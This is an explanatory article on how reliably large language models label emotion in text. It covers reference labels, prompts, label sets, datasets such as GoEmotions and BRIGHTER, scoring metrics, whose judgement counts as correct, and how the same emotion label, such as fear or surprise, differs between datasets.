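# How reliably large language models label emotion in text: effects of the reference labels, the prompt and the label words

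## What a language model is asked to do when it labels emotion

Emotion labelling means attaching one or more emotion names to a piece of text, such as *anger* to a complaint, *gratitude* to a thank-you note or *neutral* to a train timetable. It is part of affective computing, the branch of computer science concerned with human feelings, and people use it in healthcare, customer service and social research. Until a few years ago, they trained a dedicated program for the task on thousands of texts that people had already labelled. Many now use a large language model, a general-purpose program such as GPT or Llama that is trained on vast amounts of text and responds to instructions in ordinary language. They paste in the text, ask which emotion it expresses and treat the reply as data. The quality of those data depends heavily on choices people make before and after running the model.

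### One message, step by step

The line "You know? Forget it!", from the American sitcom *Friends*, does not by itself show what the speaker feels. When three people labelled it for *MELD*, a collection of dialogue from the series (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018), one chose sadness, one disgust and one anger.

Scoring a model on this line requires reference labels, the answers that count as correct (often called ground truth). Poria and colleagues used the majority vote and dropped lines on which all three annotators differed, although a data sample elsewhere in their paper shows this line labeled sadness. In *SemEval-2018 Task 1*, a competition for language software, Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2018) kept every emotion that more than a quarter of the annotators had chosen, so all three labels would count as correct. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues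 (2020) sent lines like this one to two more raters and, before training a model, removed every label that only one person had picked, which might have left the line with no label.

The designer next chooses the label set, the list of emotions the model can pick from. If the list is anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, the model can't answer "frustration", though that is arguably the best word for the line. The designer also decides whether each text gets exactly one label (a single-label task) or as many as apply (a multi-label task). Each category needs a label word to name it in the prompt, and using "happy" instead of "happiness" can change the model's answers.

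In *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*, Amin, Mao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts with the same three parts: a role ("You are an expert at sentiment analysis"), a description of the task with the allowed labels, and strict rules on the form of the answer, including a ban on phrases like "My guess is". For the sitcom line, a prompt of this kind would tell the model that it is an expert at emotion analysis, ask for the one emotion the speaker expresses, and allow only the six names above or "neutral" as an answer. Amin and colleagues forbade "neutral" in their sentiment prompt, so the model had to label even a flat statement of fact as positive or negative.

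A prompt like this is zero-shot: it contains instructions and the text, but no labelled examples. Adding labelled examples makes it few-shot. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHTER*, put eight in each prompt. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes them through further training on labelled examples, which produces a specialised model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that a fine-tuned model usually needs new training for each dataset, while a general model can be adapted by rewriting the prompt. Their survey also found that fine-tuned models did better on the finer emotion categories, but that finding dates from the GPT-3.5 generation.

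The analyst still has to convert the model's reply into a label. A model may put the word in a sentence, give two emotions where the prompt allows one, or return a word that is not on the list, and the analyst needs a rule for each case. Amin and colleagues excluded replies that they could not parse simply, and their strict format rules kept such replies rare.

Finally, the analyst counts the labels. If the model returns "anger" for 1,200 of 10,000 lines, the analyst may report that 12% of the lines are angry. That figure estimates prevalence, the share of texts that carry a given label, and it depends on every choice described above.

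### The lists of emotions

Most label sets go back to six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman singled out: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and enjoyment (his 1992 term; later datasets use "joy" or "happiness"). In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), Ekman argued that each basic emotion evolved to deal with a recurring task of life. He treated each one as a family of related states with a shared theme, so many emotion words name variations within one family. His strongest evidence came from facial expressions, though he considered the evidence for a distinct surprise expression less firm, and he described the article as "more of a research agenda than a theory about emotion". The scheme therefore had little support from text when it was adopted for labelling text. It also has only one clearly pleasant category, which has to cover pride, relief and love.

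Robert Plutchik's 1980 scheme adds anticipation and trust to the six, making eight. It also arranges related states by strength, so annoyance is a weaker form of anger and rage a stronger one. *XED* (Öhman, Pàmies and colleagues, 2020) labels lines from film subtitles with these eight emotions plus neutral.

Demszky and colleagues built a much longer list for Reddit comments. They drew on psychological research, let raters in a pilot study suggest missing labels, and tried to limit overlap between categories. They ended with 27 emotions, including admiration, gratitude, curiosity, disappointment and embarrassment, plus a neutral label. These emotions can be grouped into Ekman's six. Annoyance and disapproval become anger, nervousness becomes fear, grief and remorse become sadness, and every positive emotion becomes joy. All the emotions the team classed as ambiguous, including curiosity and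 confusion, become surprise.

Another approach rates each feeling on scales instead of naming it. Valence runs from negative to positive and arousal from passive to active. Mohammad and colleagues add dominance, from submissive to dominant, which helps distinguish rage from terror, since both are negative and highly active. A model using these scales returns numbers, which researchers can compare with average human ratings. Ekman once thought a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant was enough, but the findings on faces changed his mind.

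### The datasets behind the reference labels

Eight collections recur in research on this subject, including the following three from the table below. Zahiri and Choi (2017) produced EmoryNLP in *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks*. It also uses *Friends* but takes its labels from Willcox's "feeling wheel". Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) filmed actors in scripted and improvised scenes for *IEMOCAP*. For *DailyDialog*, Li, Su and colleagues (2017) gathered example conversations from websites for English learners.

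| Dataset | Texts | Label set | Labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 58,009 English Reddit comments | 27 emotions and neutral | one or more |
| SemEval-2018 E-c | Tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish | Plutchik's eight, love, optimism, pessimism and neutral | one or more |
| BRIGHTER | Nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages | Ekman's six and neutral | one or more |
| XED | Film subtitle lines in English and Finnish | Plutchik's eight and neutral | one or more |
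| MELD | About 13,000 lines from *Friends* | Ekman's six and neutral | one |
| EmoryNLP | 12,606 lines from *Friends* | Sad, mad, scared, powerful, peaceful, joyful, neutral | one |
| IEMOCAP | About 12 hours of two-person scenes with ten actors | Usually happy, sad, angry, excited, frustrated, neutral | one |
| DailyDialog | 13,118 dialogues for English practice | Ekman's six and "other" | one |

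The IEMOCAP row includes the word "usually" because the label set changed over time. Busso and colleagues planned the scenes around happiness, anger, sadness, frustration and a neutral state, then added disgust, fear, excitement and surprise to the annotators' list. Later work such as *M2FNet* (2022) scores models on six of these labels. IEMOCAP also includes ratings of valence, activation and dominance, according to the University of Southern California, which made the recordings. BRIGHTER has no disgust category in its English part and no surprise category in its Afrikaans part, because too few texts had those labels.

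The way the texts were collected matters as much as the list of emotions. Mohammad and colleagues searched Twitter for emotional words such as "angry" and "frustrated", and only 2.7% of their English tweets were neutral. In DailyDialog, 83% of utterances have none of the six emotion labels. Li and colleagues put these utterances in a category called "other", which they meant for other emotions, but *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) lists the category as neutral.

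Annotators also had different evidence in different datasets. XED's annotators saw single subtitle lines without context, while MELD's could watch the clip. A language model that gets only the MELD transcript therefore has to match labels that rest partly on facial expressions and tone of voice.

### How to score the answers

Suppose the reference labels for 100 messages are 80 neutral, 12 joy and 8 anger, and a model falls back on "neutral" whenever a message is unclear. These invented numbers show what happens:

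| Reference label | Model: neutral | Model: joy | Model: anger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 76 | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Joy | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Anger | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 6 | 4 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. It answered "joy" six times and was right four times, so precision for joy is 4/6, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model found: 4 of 12, or 0.33. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

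F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives 0.44 for joy, 0.33 for anger and 0.89 for neutral.

These three values have to be combined into one score. A weighted average counts each category by its number of texts and comes to 0.80, because most of the texts are neutral. Macro-F1 counts the categories equally and comes to 0.56. The gap is wider for a useless model that answers "neutral" to everything, which would be correct on 80 messages out of 100 and have a weighted average of 0.71 but a macro-F1 of only 0.30. On DailyDialog, where the remainder category is even larger, a high weighted score may be very weak evidence that a model can recognise emotion.

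Macro-F1 has the opposite weakness, since a few rare texts can pull it down. Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on GoEmotions and reached a macro-F1 of 0.46. The model's F1 was 0.86 for gratitude and zero for grief, the rarest emotion in the set, and macro-F1 weights the two equally. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports the same model's micro-F1, which pools all the decisions before computing one score, as 0.51. A later fine-tuned model in *Emo Pillars* (2025) reached 0.55 on the dataset. These scores are modest for models trained on the dataset's own labels.

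Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, human or machine, after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the model matches the reference labels on 82 of 100 messages. Two labellers who assigned labels at random, at the rates in the table, would agree on about 73, since 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.12 + 0.04 × 0.08 is 0.73. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or 0.33. The model that always answers "neutral" has a kappa of zero.

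Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score considerably. Öhman and colleagues copied their English labels onto the Finnish versions of the same subtitles and compared them with labels from Finnish annotators. The two sets matched more than 90% of the time, but kappa averaged only 0.44, probably because any given emotion is missing from most lines and both sets agree on that.

Fleiss' kappa measures how far three or more people agree beyond chance. It was 0.43 for MELD, compared with 0.34 for an earlier labelling of the same television series from transcripts alone. Poria and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the video, but the annotators had also changed, from five crowd workers per line to three graduate students. For EmoryNLP, Zahiri and Choi started with 37 labels and found a kappa of 0.008. They then cut the list to seven labels, and kappa was still only about 0.14.

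### Three problems that share the name "bias"

Writers on this subject use "bias" for at least three things, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

Label bias is the systematic over- or under-use of a category compared with the reference labels. The model in the worked example answers "joy" 6 times and "anger" 4 times, where the reference has 12 and 8, so a report based on its answers would halve the counts of both emotions. Label bias depends only on totals, so a model that missed eight joyful messages and called eight others joyful by mistake would have no label bias for joy despite making sixteen errors.

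Instability is a change in the answers when only the form of the question changes. One can detect it without reference labels by comparing a model's answers to two prompts that are reworded or reordered but meant to ask the same thing. Position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, is one cause. Muhammad and colleagues tried three paraphrases of one prompt on English texts, and Llama-3.3-70B had macro-F1 scores of 0.62, 0.66 and 0.63. Even when scores are close, many individual answers can differ, because two variants may be wrong about different texts. The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 are much more stable on coarse categories.

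Disagreement with a particular set of reference labels is the hardest of the three to interpret. If a model labels "You know? Forget it!" as anger and the reference label is sadness, the answer is scored as an error, even though one of the three people who watched the scene also chose anger. Even if the model gives that answer under every prompt variant and uses each category at the right overall rate, whether it is mistaken depends on whose reading of the line the measurement was supposed to capture.

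## Deciding whose judgement counts as the correct emotion

A label can be correct about what the writer felt, what the writer meant to express, what a particular reader perceives, or what most readers perceive. These are often the same emotion. When a customer writes "thank you so much" after a refund, all four are probably gratitude. Irony, private circumstances and missing background make them differ, and a model that does well on one can then do badly on another.

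### One sentence, four answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* that "I love morning classes" can express joy or annoyance. Suppose a student posts it after sleeping through an exam. She feels embarrassed but means to express annoyance through sarcasm. A friend who knows about the exam takes the post as a joke and perceives amusement. Of three strangers who see only the post, two choose joy and one chooses annoyance, so the majority label is joy. All four emotions are on the GoEmotions list. A model that answers "joy" matches the majority label, but not what the student felt, what she meant to express or what her friend perceived.

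The friend and the strangers differ because the friend has context, which most annotators lack. Li and colleagues found that many of the posts outsiders misread most badly came from Reddit discussions, where the annotators could not see the rest of the conversation.

Majority voting further changes the reference labels by dropping minority readings, and it can produce a label that nobody chose. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues collected new labels for Reddit comments in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*. They kept each emotion that at least two of three annotators had picked and entered "neutral" if there was none. Under that rule, a comment that one person calls annoyed, another disappointed and a third embarrassed becomes neutral, and a model that answers "annoyance" is marked wrong.

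### How well outsiders recover what writers report

Li and colleagues measured how readers' emotion labels differ from writers' own. They asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit 729 of their own posts and tick every emotion on the GoEmotions list that they believed each post expressed. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

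Scored against the writers' own labels, the majority vote of the models reached a macro-F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for the similar readers and 0.28 for the dissimilar readers. On at least half the posts, the majority label of the dissimilar readers shared no emotion with the writer's. The models outscored the similar readers because of higher recall, finding 50% of the emotions that writers reported compared with 29%, while precision was 0.38 for both. Voting may explain part of this difference, because the models agreed with one another more than people did, so fewer of their labels were dropped for lacking a majority. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race barely improved their answers.

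Outsiders did well when the post named the feeling or contained a phrase such as "thank you". They did badly on posts such as one introducing a pet dove, which the writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. They also missed cases where writers chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language, though some of those writers may have labelled carelessly. Li and colleagues kept doubtful self-reports in the data because nobody else can check them, a permanent weakness of using the writer's own label as the reference.

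Outside annotators can also see emotions that the writer doesn't report. In the customer-service chats studied in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants labelled their own messages and outside annotators labelled them again. Of the messages that either the participant or the annotator labelled as gratitude, 56% had that label only from the annotator. For desire, it was 91%. The annotators may have relied on words such as "thank you" and "want", which customers use whatever they feel. They also labelled some messages as neutral when the customer had reported annoyance. A company that relies on outside labels could therefore overcount grateful customers and overlook irritated ones.

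### Restoring the word the writer chose

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues treat the emotion word the writer used as the correct label, so they don't have to ask anyone to label the text. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which the writer names a feeling after a phrase such as "I feel" or "I am", then hid the emotion word and asked 14 language models to restore it. In one post, somebody without acting experience has won a film role and worries that the director will find out; the hidden word is "afraid". The dataset, EXPRESS, covers 251 emotion words, and its posts average 259 words.

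The team scored each answer in two ways. Lexical accuracy is the share of hidden words that the model restored exactly. Vector accuracy also accepts some synonyms. It represents each word as ten yes-or-no values, one for each of Plutchik's eight emotions and one each for positive and negative sentiment, and counts an answer as correct if all ten match those of the hidden word. "Angry" and "furious" have the same ten values, so either is accepted in place of the other.

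With no examples in the prompt, lexical accuracy ranged from 0.051 to 0.318 and vector accuracy from 0.097 to 0.388. GPT-4o, the strongest general model in the test, scored 0.313 and 0.388. Four labelled examples from similar posts raised its scores to 0.364 and 0.436. Giving it the full post instead of an extract made no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered most of their scores.

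These scores don't show what share of emotions a model understands, because the test partly measures skill at guessing words. RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019, did about as well as GPT-4o because it was trained to fill in blanks. The three best general models often answered "grateful" where the writer had put "thankful", which hardly matters for most purposes. The same models made more serious mistakes when they replaced "terrified" with "afraid", and when they used "frustrated" and "anxious" for many feelings that writers had described more precisely, such as "disheartened" and "restless".

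To find out how bad the mismatches were, Shu and colleagues took 213 posts for which GPT-4o, prompted with examples, had given a word whose vector values differed from those of the writer's word. Three experts with doctorates in psychology or related fields compared the two words without knowing which was the writer's. By majority vote, they chose GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, judged the two equally good for five, and reached no majority on 22. Agreement among the experts was low (Fleiss' kappa = 0.21).

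One expert wrote down the reasons for each choice and grouped them into codes, which the other two then applied. The counts add up all three experts' choices:

| Reason for preferring a word | Writer's word | GPT-4o's word |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the other words in the post | 101 | 58 |
| Has the right level of detail | 39 | 69 |
| Fits a published definition of the emotion | 25 | 57 |
| Has the right intensity | 20 | 37 |
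| Follows more logically from the situation | 25 | 20 |
| Has the right positive or negative tone | 24 | 19 |
| Matches how people talk about such situations | 18 | 13 |
| Fits whether the event has happened yet | 16 | 16 |
| Fits research on typical feelings in such situations | 9 | 11 |

In another 57 cases an expert thought either word would do, and in four the post gave too little information to choose. The experts preferred the writers' words mostly because they fit the rest of the post, and GPT-4o's more often because they were specific or matched a textbook definition. One expert chose GPT-4o's "frustrated" over the writer's "numb" because the post described other feelings, which a numb person would not have. That is a reasonable view of what "numb" means, but weak evidence about what the writer felt.

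### When people prefer the model's label

Two studies from the University of Michigan put the same kind of question to non-experts. Niu, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2024), in *From Text to Emotion*, had GPT-4 label 500 texts from each of three datasets. Scored against the human labels, it did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT model. The team then took the texts on which GPT-4 and the dataset had no label in common and showed both answers, unmarked, to four students. In the larger follow-up, published in 2025, Niu and colleagues recruited 59 American crowd workers and tested 990 texts on which the two sets of labels differed at all. Both groups mostly preferred GPT-4's labels:

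| Dataset | Categories | Four students (2024) | 59 crowd workers (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | 7 | 62.3% | 60.7% |
| SemEval | 11 | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| GoEmotions | 28 | 71.1% | 66.4% |

The overall figure in the 2025 study was 62%, and 53 of the 59 workers preferred GPT-4 on more than half of the texts. The workers also rated every label for accuracy on a seven-point scale. The three lowest ratings went to 24.3% of the original human labels and 15.1% of GPT-4's. The top rating, "totally accurate", went to 19.2% of the human labels and 29.8% of GPT-4's.

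GPT-4's advantage was greatest on GoEmotions, which has the longest list of categories, though in the 2025 study it was slightly smaller with 11 categories than with 7. Niu and colleagues suspect that long lists tire people more than they affect the model. They tested the effect on people by giving separate groups of annotators the same Reddit comments with either 11 or 30 categories. Annotators with the longer list took 25 seconds per comment instead of 18 and agreed with each other less. Those with the shorter list felt restricted by it on a third of the comments. The students in the 2024 study also disliked short lists. They preferred GPT-4's free description of an emotion to its choice from the list 73.8% of the time on SemEval, but only 55.2% of the time on GoEmotions.

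These results are good evidence that many reference labels are poor and that scoring a model against them can understate its ability. The workers did not know which label came from GPT-4, and the preference for its labels held in every dataset and among nearly all workers. If the correct label is the one a typical American reader would accept as a description of the text, GPT-4 did better than the datasets' own annotators where the two disagreed.

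The workers' votes don't prove that GPT-4 was right about the writers. The workers had to judge how well each label reflected the writer's emotion, but they knew no more about the writer than GPT-4 did. The problem is clearest in ISEAR. For this dataset, researchers asked people in 27 countries to describe a time when they felt a particular emotion, such as shame or anger, so the reference label is the emotion the writer set out to describe. When 60.7% of votes favoured GPT-4's label over the reference label, the voters were overruling the writer. GPT-4 labelled 260 of the accounts of anger as sadness and only 27 of the accounts of sadness as anger. A reader may well find that sadness better describes some of these accounts of anger, but the writers were describing anger. The imbalance ran the other way in GoEmotions, where "anger" may not cover the same range of feelings.

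Preference is also a weak test because seeing a label can sway the evaluator. Somebody who sees "disappointment" beside a vague complaint may start to find disappointment in it, which favours a model that produces conventional, well-fitting words. A stricter design would have evaluators write down their own label before seeing either candidate. The workers also often disagreed: on texts where all three felt confident that they could describe the emotion, they made the same choice only 40.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

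GPT-4's labels were preferred less often on texts that mentioned another user, contained questions or referred to the future. Niu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble with time and with social cues outside the text, but they had too few texts to be sure.

### What newer models change

The models in these preference studies date from 2023 and 2024. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 accounts of recent events. The writers, who were in the United States and Britain, reported every emotion they had felt. Five other people read each of 500 accounts and guessed the writer's emotions, so the team could compare the models' scores with a human score.

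On negative emotions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.63 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64, compared with 0.56 for the human readers. These are F1 scores calculated for each text and then averaged. On positive emotions the readers scored 0.62, GPT-5.2 0.56 and Claude 0.49, and the models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration. The readers' lead on positive emotions depends on the metric, since the three micro-F1 scores were all between 0.52 and 0.54. The best models of early 2026 were therefore about as good as an attentive stranger, who is often wrong, at working out what a writer felt.

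Some of the missing information is known only to the writer. When Sun and colleagues gave the models the writer's explanation of what the event had meant, micro-F1 and macro-F1 rose for most models. When the models wrote that explanation themselves, the scores for negative emotions mostly fell, by 0.10 per text for GPT-5.2. The models tended to exaggerate the emotion in their explanations, which may have misled them. People also evaluated the models' explanations but not their emotion labels, so the study does not repeat the GPT-4 comparison with a newer model.

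Self-reports also vary with when people make them. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared speakers' ratings of themselves with observers' ratings, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In one collection, people rated their feelings straight after a monologue, and agreement with observers was 0.30 for valence and about zero for arousal. In IEMOCAP, actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and agreement was 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal. The team thinks the delay is the likely reason for the difference. People who watch themselves on film have some of the same evidence as an observer, so their ratings may be a weaker guide to what they felt at the time.

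A recent open model, gpt-oss-20B, scored about the same as the human observers when given the monologue transcripts, with 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for arousal. Its valence score reached 0.8 on the monologues rated most personally important to the speaker, but was near zero at the two lowest levels of importance. The same model had assigned the importance ratings, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them for obvious errors, so the pattern needs confirmation with human ratings. If it holds, an analyst could trust a model's reading of someone's mood more in a message about a divorce than in one about a film plot, but would still learn little about how agitated the person was.

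### Readers from different cultures

The majority answer also depends on which readers are asked. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a benchmark of everyday situations that people in different cultures react to differently. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many East Asians and calm or celebration to others. The benchmark has the same 1,566 situations in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. At least five native speakers chose among 14 emotions for each item, and their majority vote became the correct answer for that language. A model that gives the same answer to all seven versions of a situation therefore counts as wrong in some of them.

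Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of 17 models on the text-only items, averaged 47% across the languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 62% of the English items but only 30% of the Japanese ones. Writing the prompt in the same language as the text did not reliably improve accuracy. On the Japanese items with pictures, Gemma 3 27B scored 30% with Japanese prompts and 44% with English ones.

These percentages don't measure how often cultures disagree, because the team used three language models to search about 42,000 candidate situations for those whose predicted emotion changed with the language, then picked the ones with the widest differences. The benchmark does show that the correct answer can depend on the readers' culture, and that models often miss this when it does. Its labels also differ slightly from those in most datasets, because native speakers judged how a person in the situation would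 feel, not what a writer had expressed.

### Choosing and stating the target

The purpose of the measurement should determine whose judgement counts as correct. A service that looks for signs of distress needs to know what people feel, so its reference labels should be self-reports made as close to the moment as possible. A study of how the public receives a speech should use labels from readers in that public. A company sorting complaints may only need to know what customers meant to convey. Where self-reports are too expensive to collect in bulk, even a few hundred would show how much other people's labels differ from them.

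It helps to write the target down as a single sentence that names the readers, the question they answer, the evidence they see and the rule for combining their votes. An example is "the emotions that at least two of three adult readers in Kenya believe the writer expressed, judging from the message alone". The prompt should ask the model the same question. Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the emotions "expressed by the writer", while Sun and colleagues told their models to put themselves in the writer's place. Either wording can be right if the people who supplied the reference labels answered the same question. The model should also see what the annotators saw, including earlier messages in a conversation. Niu and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators who had context gave labels closer to the speakers' own reports.

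Scoring individual readers against the same reference labels shows how the model compares with people. An F1 of 0.63 on negative emotions is modest, for example, but human readers reached only 0.56. Keeping every annotator's vote is also useful, because a majority label alone doesn't show whether any annotators disagreed.

Using a model to clean the reference labels is risky if the same model, or a similar one, will be scored against them. Niu and colleagues removed every GoEmotions text for which GPT-4 and the human annotators had no label in common, which cut the training set from 42,287 texts to 16,592. The filtered data may be useful for training a smaller model, but a test set filtered this way would leave out the texts most likely to lower GPT-4's score.

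Analysts should decide whose judgement counts as correct before they score a model, because once they have seen the results they will be tempted to choose the target that makes the model look good. When Niu and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the datasets' labels, it looked no better than a small fine-tuned model, but when other people did the judging, it looked better than the annotators.

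## Checking that the same label means the same thing in different datasets

Analysts usually take their reference labels from a public dataset. GoEmotions, XED and BRIGHTER all have a category called fear, and in all three the annotators judged the emotion of the writer or speaker, but a text that counts as fearful in one dataset may not in another. A model's score on fear can therefore depend on which dataset the analyst chose.

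### Three routes to the label "fear"

Demszky and colleagues told the GoEmotions raters to choose an emotion only if they were reasonably confident that the writer had expressed it, and to choose "neutral" if they weren't sure of any. The raters could also choose from 26 other emotions instead of fear, including nervousness.

For BRIGHTER, Muhammad and colleagues asked annotators to select every emotion that applied and rate its strength from 0 to 3. A text gets a label if at least two annotators gave the emotion a strength of 1 or more and the average strength exceeds 0.5. If two of ten annotators rate a post's fear at 3 and the other eight rate it at 0, the average is 0.6, so the post gets the fear label.

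For XED, Öhman and colleagues gave student annotators minimal instructions and asked them to take the speaker's point of view. The researchers generally kept a line if at least two annotators agreed on the emotion.

The texts also differ. Muhammad and colleagues looked for posts in which people write about their own feelings, and took some of the English ones from forums for personal stories. Demszky and colleagues used a pilot model to predict the emotion of each comment, then capped the number of comments per emotion so that common emotions would not dominate. The share of fearful texts can therefore vary between datasets because of the texts, the labelling rule or both.

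### The same texts, three classifiers

In *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (October 2026), Emily Öhman, who also led the work on XED, and Anna Koufakou tested how far the labels of these datasets match. They trained one RoBERTa encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, on the English texts of all three datasets. Each dataset had its own head, a final layer that converts those numbers into a probability for each label, and each head learned only from its own dataset's labels. They then ran every test text through the encoder and all three heads.

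They compared the five labels that the datasets share: anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The three datasets form six ordered pairs, so there were 30 comparisons. They trained the model three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

Each head is a trained classifier that approximates how one dataset's annotators would have labelled a text. The experiment therefore concerns the reference labels used to score models such as GPT and Claude, not how those models label fear. But a head also learns from the kind of text in its training set, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the labelling rules.

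The largest gap was for fear. On the 2,765 English test texts from BRIGHTER, the BRIGHTER head flagged 70.8% as fearful and the GoEmotions head 7.6%. The two heads differed in how fearful a text had to be to get the label, but they ranked the texts in nearly the same order from least to most fearful. Their rank correlation was 0.897, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

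Suppose a language model labeled 40% of these texts as fearful. It would seem to miss many fearful texts when judged against labels like BRIGHTER's, and to apply the fear label about five times too often when judged against labels like those of GoEmotions. An analyst could report label bias in either direction from the same answers.

### Four ways in which two labels can be related

Öhman and Koufakou distinguish four relationships between two heads. They define the simplest ones in log-odds, a rescaling of probability:

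log-odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are 0 for a probability of 0.5, negative for lower probabilities and positive for higher ones. In the table, A and B are the probabilities that two heads assign to the same label for the same text, and L(A) and L(B) are their log-odds.

| Relationship | Formula | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | L(B) = L(A) + b | How readily the heads give the label overall |
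| Affine | L(B) = a × L(A) + b, with a above 0 | Also how sharply scores rise from doubtful to clear cases |
| Monotonic | B = g(A), where g always increases | The whole scale, possibly unevenly, with the order of texts unchanged |
| Different ordering | No increasing g fits | Which texts score higher for the emotion |

A constant shift is what one would expect if the datasets differed only in how common the emotion is. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a text is fearful have two parts:

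L(fear, given the text) = ln(P(text | fear) / P(text | no fear)) + ln(π / (1 − π))

The first part measures how much more typical the text is of fearful writing than of other writing. The second depends only on π, the share of training texts with the label. If fearful texts in the two datasets are alike, and so are the other texts, the first part is the same for both heads and only the second differs.

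Suppose 5% of the texts in one training set are labelled "fear" and 50% in another. The log-odds of these shares are ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94 and ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, so the second head's log-odds are 2.94 higher for every text. A text that scores 0.30 with the first head has log-odds of −0.85. Adding 2.94 gives 2.10, a probability of 0.89. A text that scores 0.10 with the first head scores 0.68 with the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the second head flags the two texts, but both heads rank them in the same order.

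To see how much of the real disagreement was of this kind, Öhman and Koufakou measured the average gap between two heads' probabilities for the same text. They then corrected one head's scores in increasingly flexible ways and measured the gap again on separate texts:

| Correction | Average gap over the 30 comparisons |
|---|---|
| None | 0.193 |
| Shift calculated from training prevalence alone | 0.096 |
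| Best constant shift | 0.076 |
| Best affine correction | 0.072 |
| Best monotonic correction | 0.069 |

The shift calculated from prevalence needs only the share of each label in the two training sets. It halved the gap and helped in 26 of the 30 comparisons. More flexible corrections improved little on the best constant shift. Much of the disagreement about how often an emotion occurs therefore comes from how common each label was in the training data.

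GoEmotions' separate category for nervousness does not explain the gap on fear between the GoEmotions head and the BRIGHTER head. Annotators may have used that label for milder fear, in which case combining the two categories should have narrowed the gap. Taking the higher of the two scores left the average gap at 0.517, and another way of combining them reduced it only to 0.507.

### When the heads rank the texts differently

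For surprise, neither a shift nor any other correction that keeps each head's order can reconcile the XED and BRIGHTER heads, because they rank the texts too differently. Their rankings of BRIGHTER's texts by surprise had a correlation of only 0.329. The XED head ranked "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won." near the 77th percentile, while the BRIGHTER head ranked it near the 5th. The XED head ranked "After we moved, they stopped immediately." near the 16th percentile, and the BRIGHTER head ranked it near the 89th.

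Noise does not fully explain the disagreement, because the XED head ranked the texts in much the same way each time the team retrained it (average correlation 0.848). The team also compared the two rankings with BRIGHTER's human labels. Annotators had marked surprise in 64% of the 103 texts that were in the top quarter for the BRIGHTER head and the bottom quarter for the XED head, but in only one of the 28 texts in the opposite position. The BRIGHTER head had therefore learned what BRIGHTER's annotators meant by surprise, while the XED head had learned something else.

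The label "surprise" may cover different situations in different datasets. Öhman and colleagues found that XED's annotators combined surprise with negative emotions much more often than with positive ones. In GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues found that surprise and the other emotions they classed as ambiguous were closer to the positive emotions. Recognizing surprise in a film scene about a betrayal is a different task from recognizing it in a comment under a funny photograph. Neither finding explains the BRIGHTER ranking.

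Öhman and Koufakou also ran a harder test. They trained a separate classifier on each dataset, applied it to the other two, and measured its discrimination, which is its ability to give higher scores to the texts that annotators had marked with the emotion. The transferred classifiers lost 55% of the discrimination achieved by classifiers trained on the target dataset itself. For surprise, they lost 82%.

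Part of the failure in transfer came from the cut-off. With the cut-off that suited XED, the XED classifier had an average F1 of 0.02 on BRIGHTER. With lower cut-offs chosen on BRIGHTER texts, it reached 0.56, compared with 0.70 for the native classifier. On GoEmotions, a better cut-off did not help the XED classifier, and its F1 stayed at 0.17, compared with 0.57 for the native classifier.

Agreement between two heads was also weak evidence that either one matched the annotators. The heads' rankings correlated at 0.70 or higher in 23 of the 30 comparisons, but in 15 of those 23, the separately trained classifier still lost at least half of the native discrimination. One possible reason is that the heads shared an encoder trained on all three datasets, while each separately trained classifier learned from only one.

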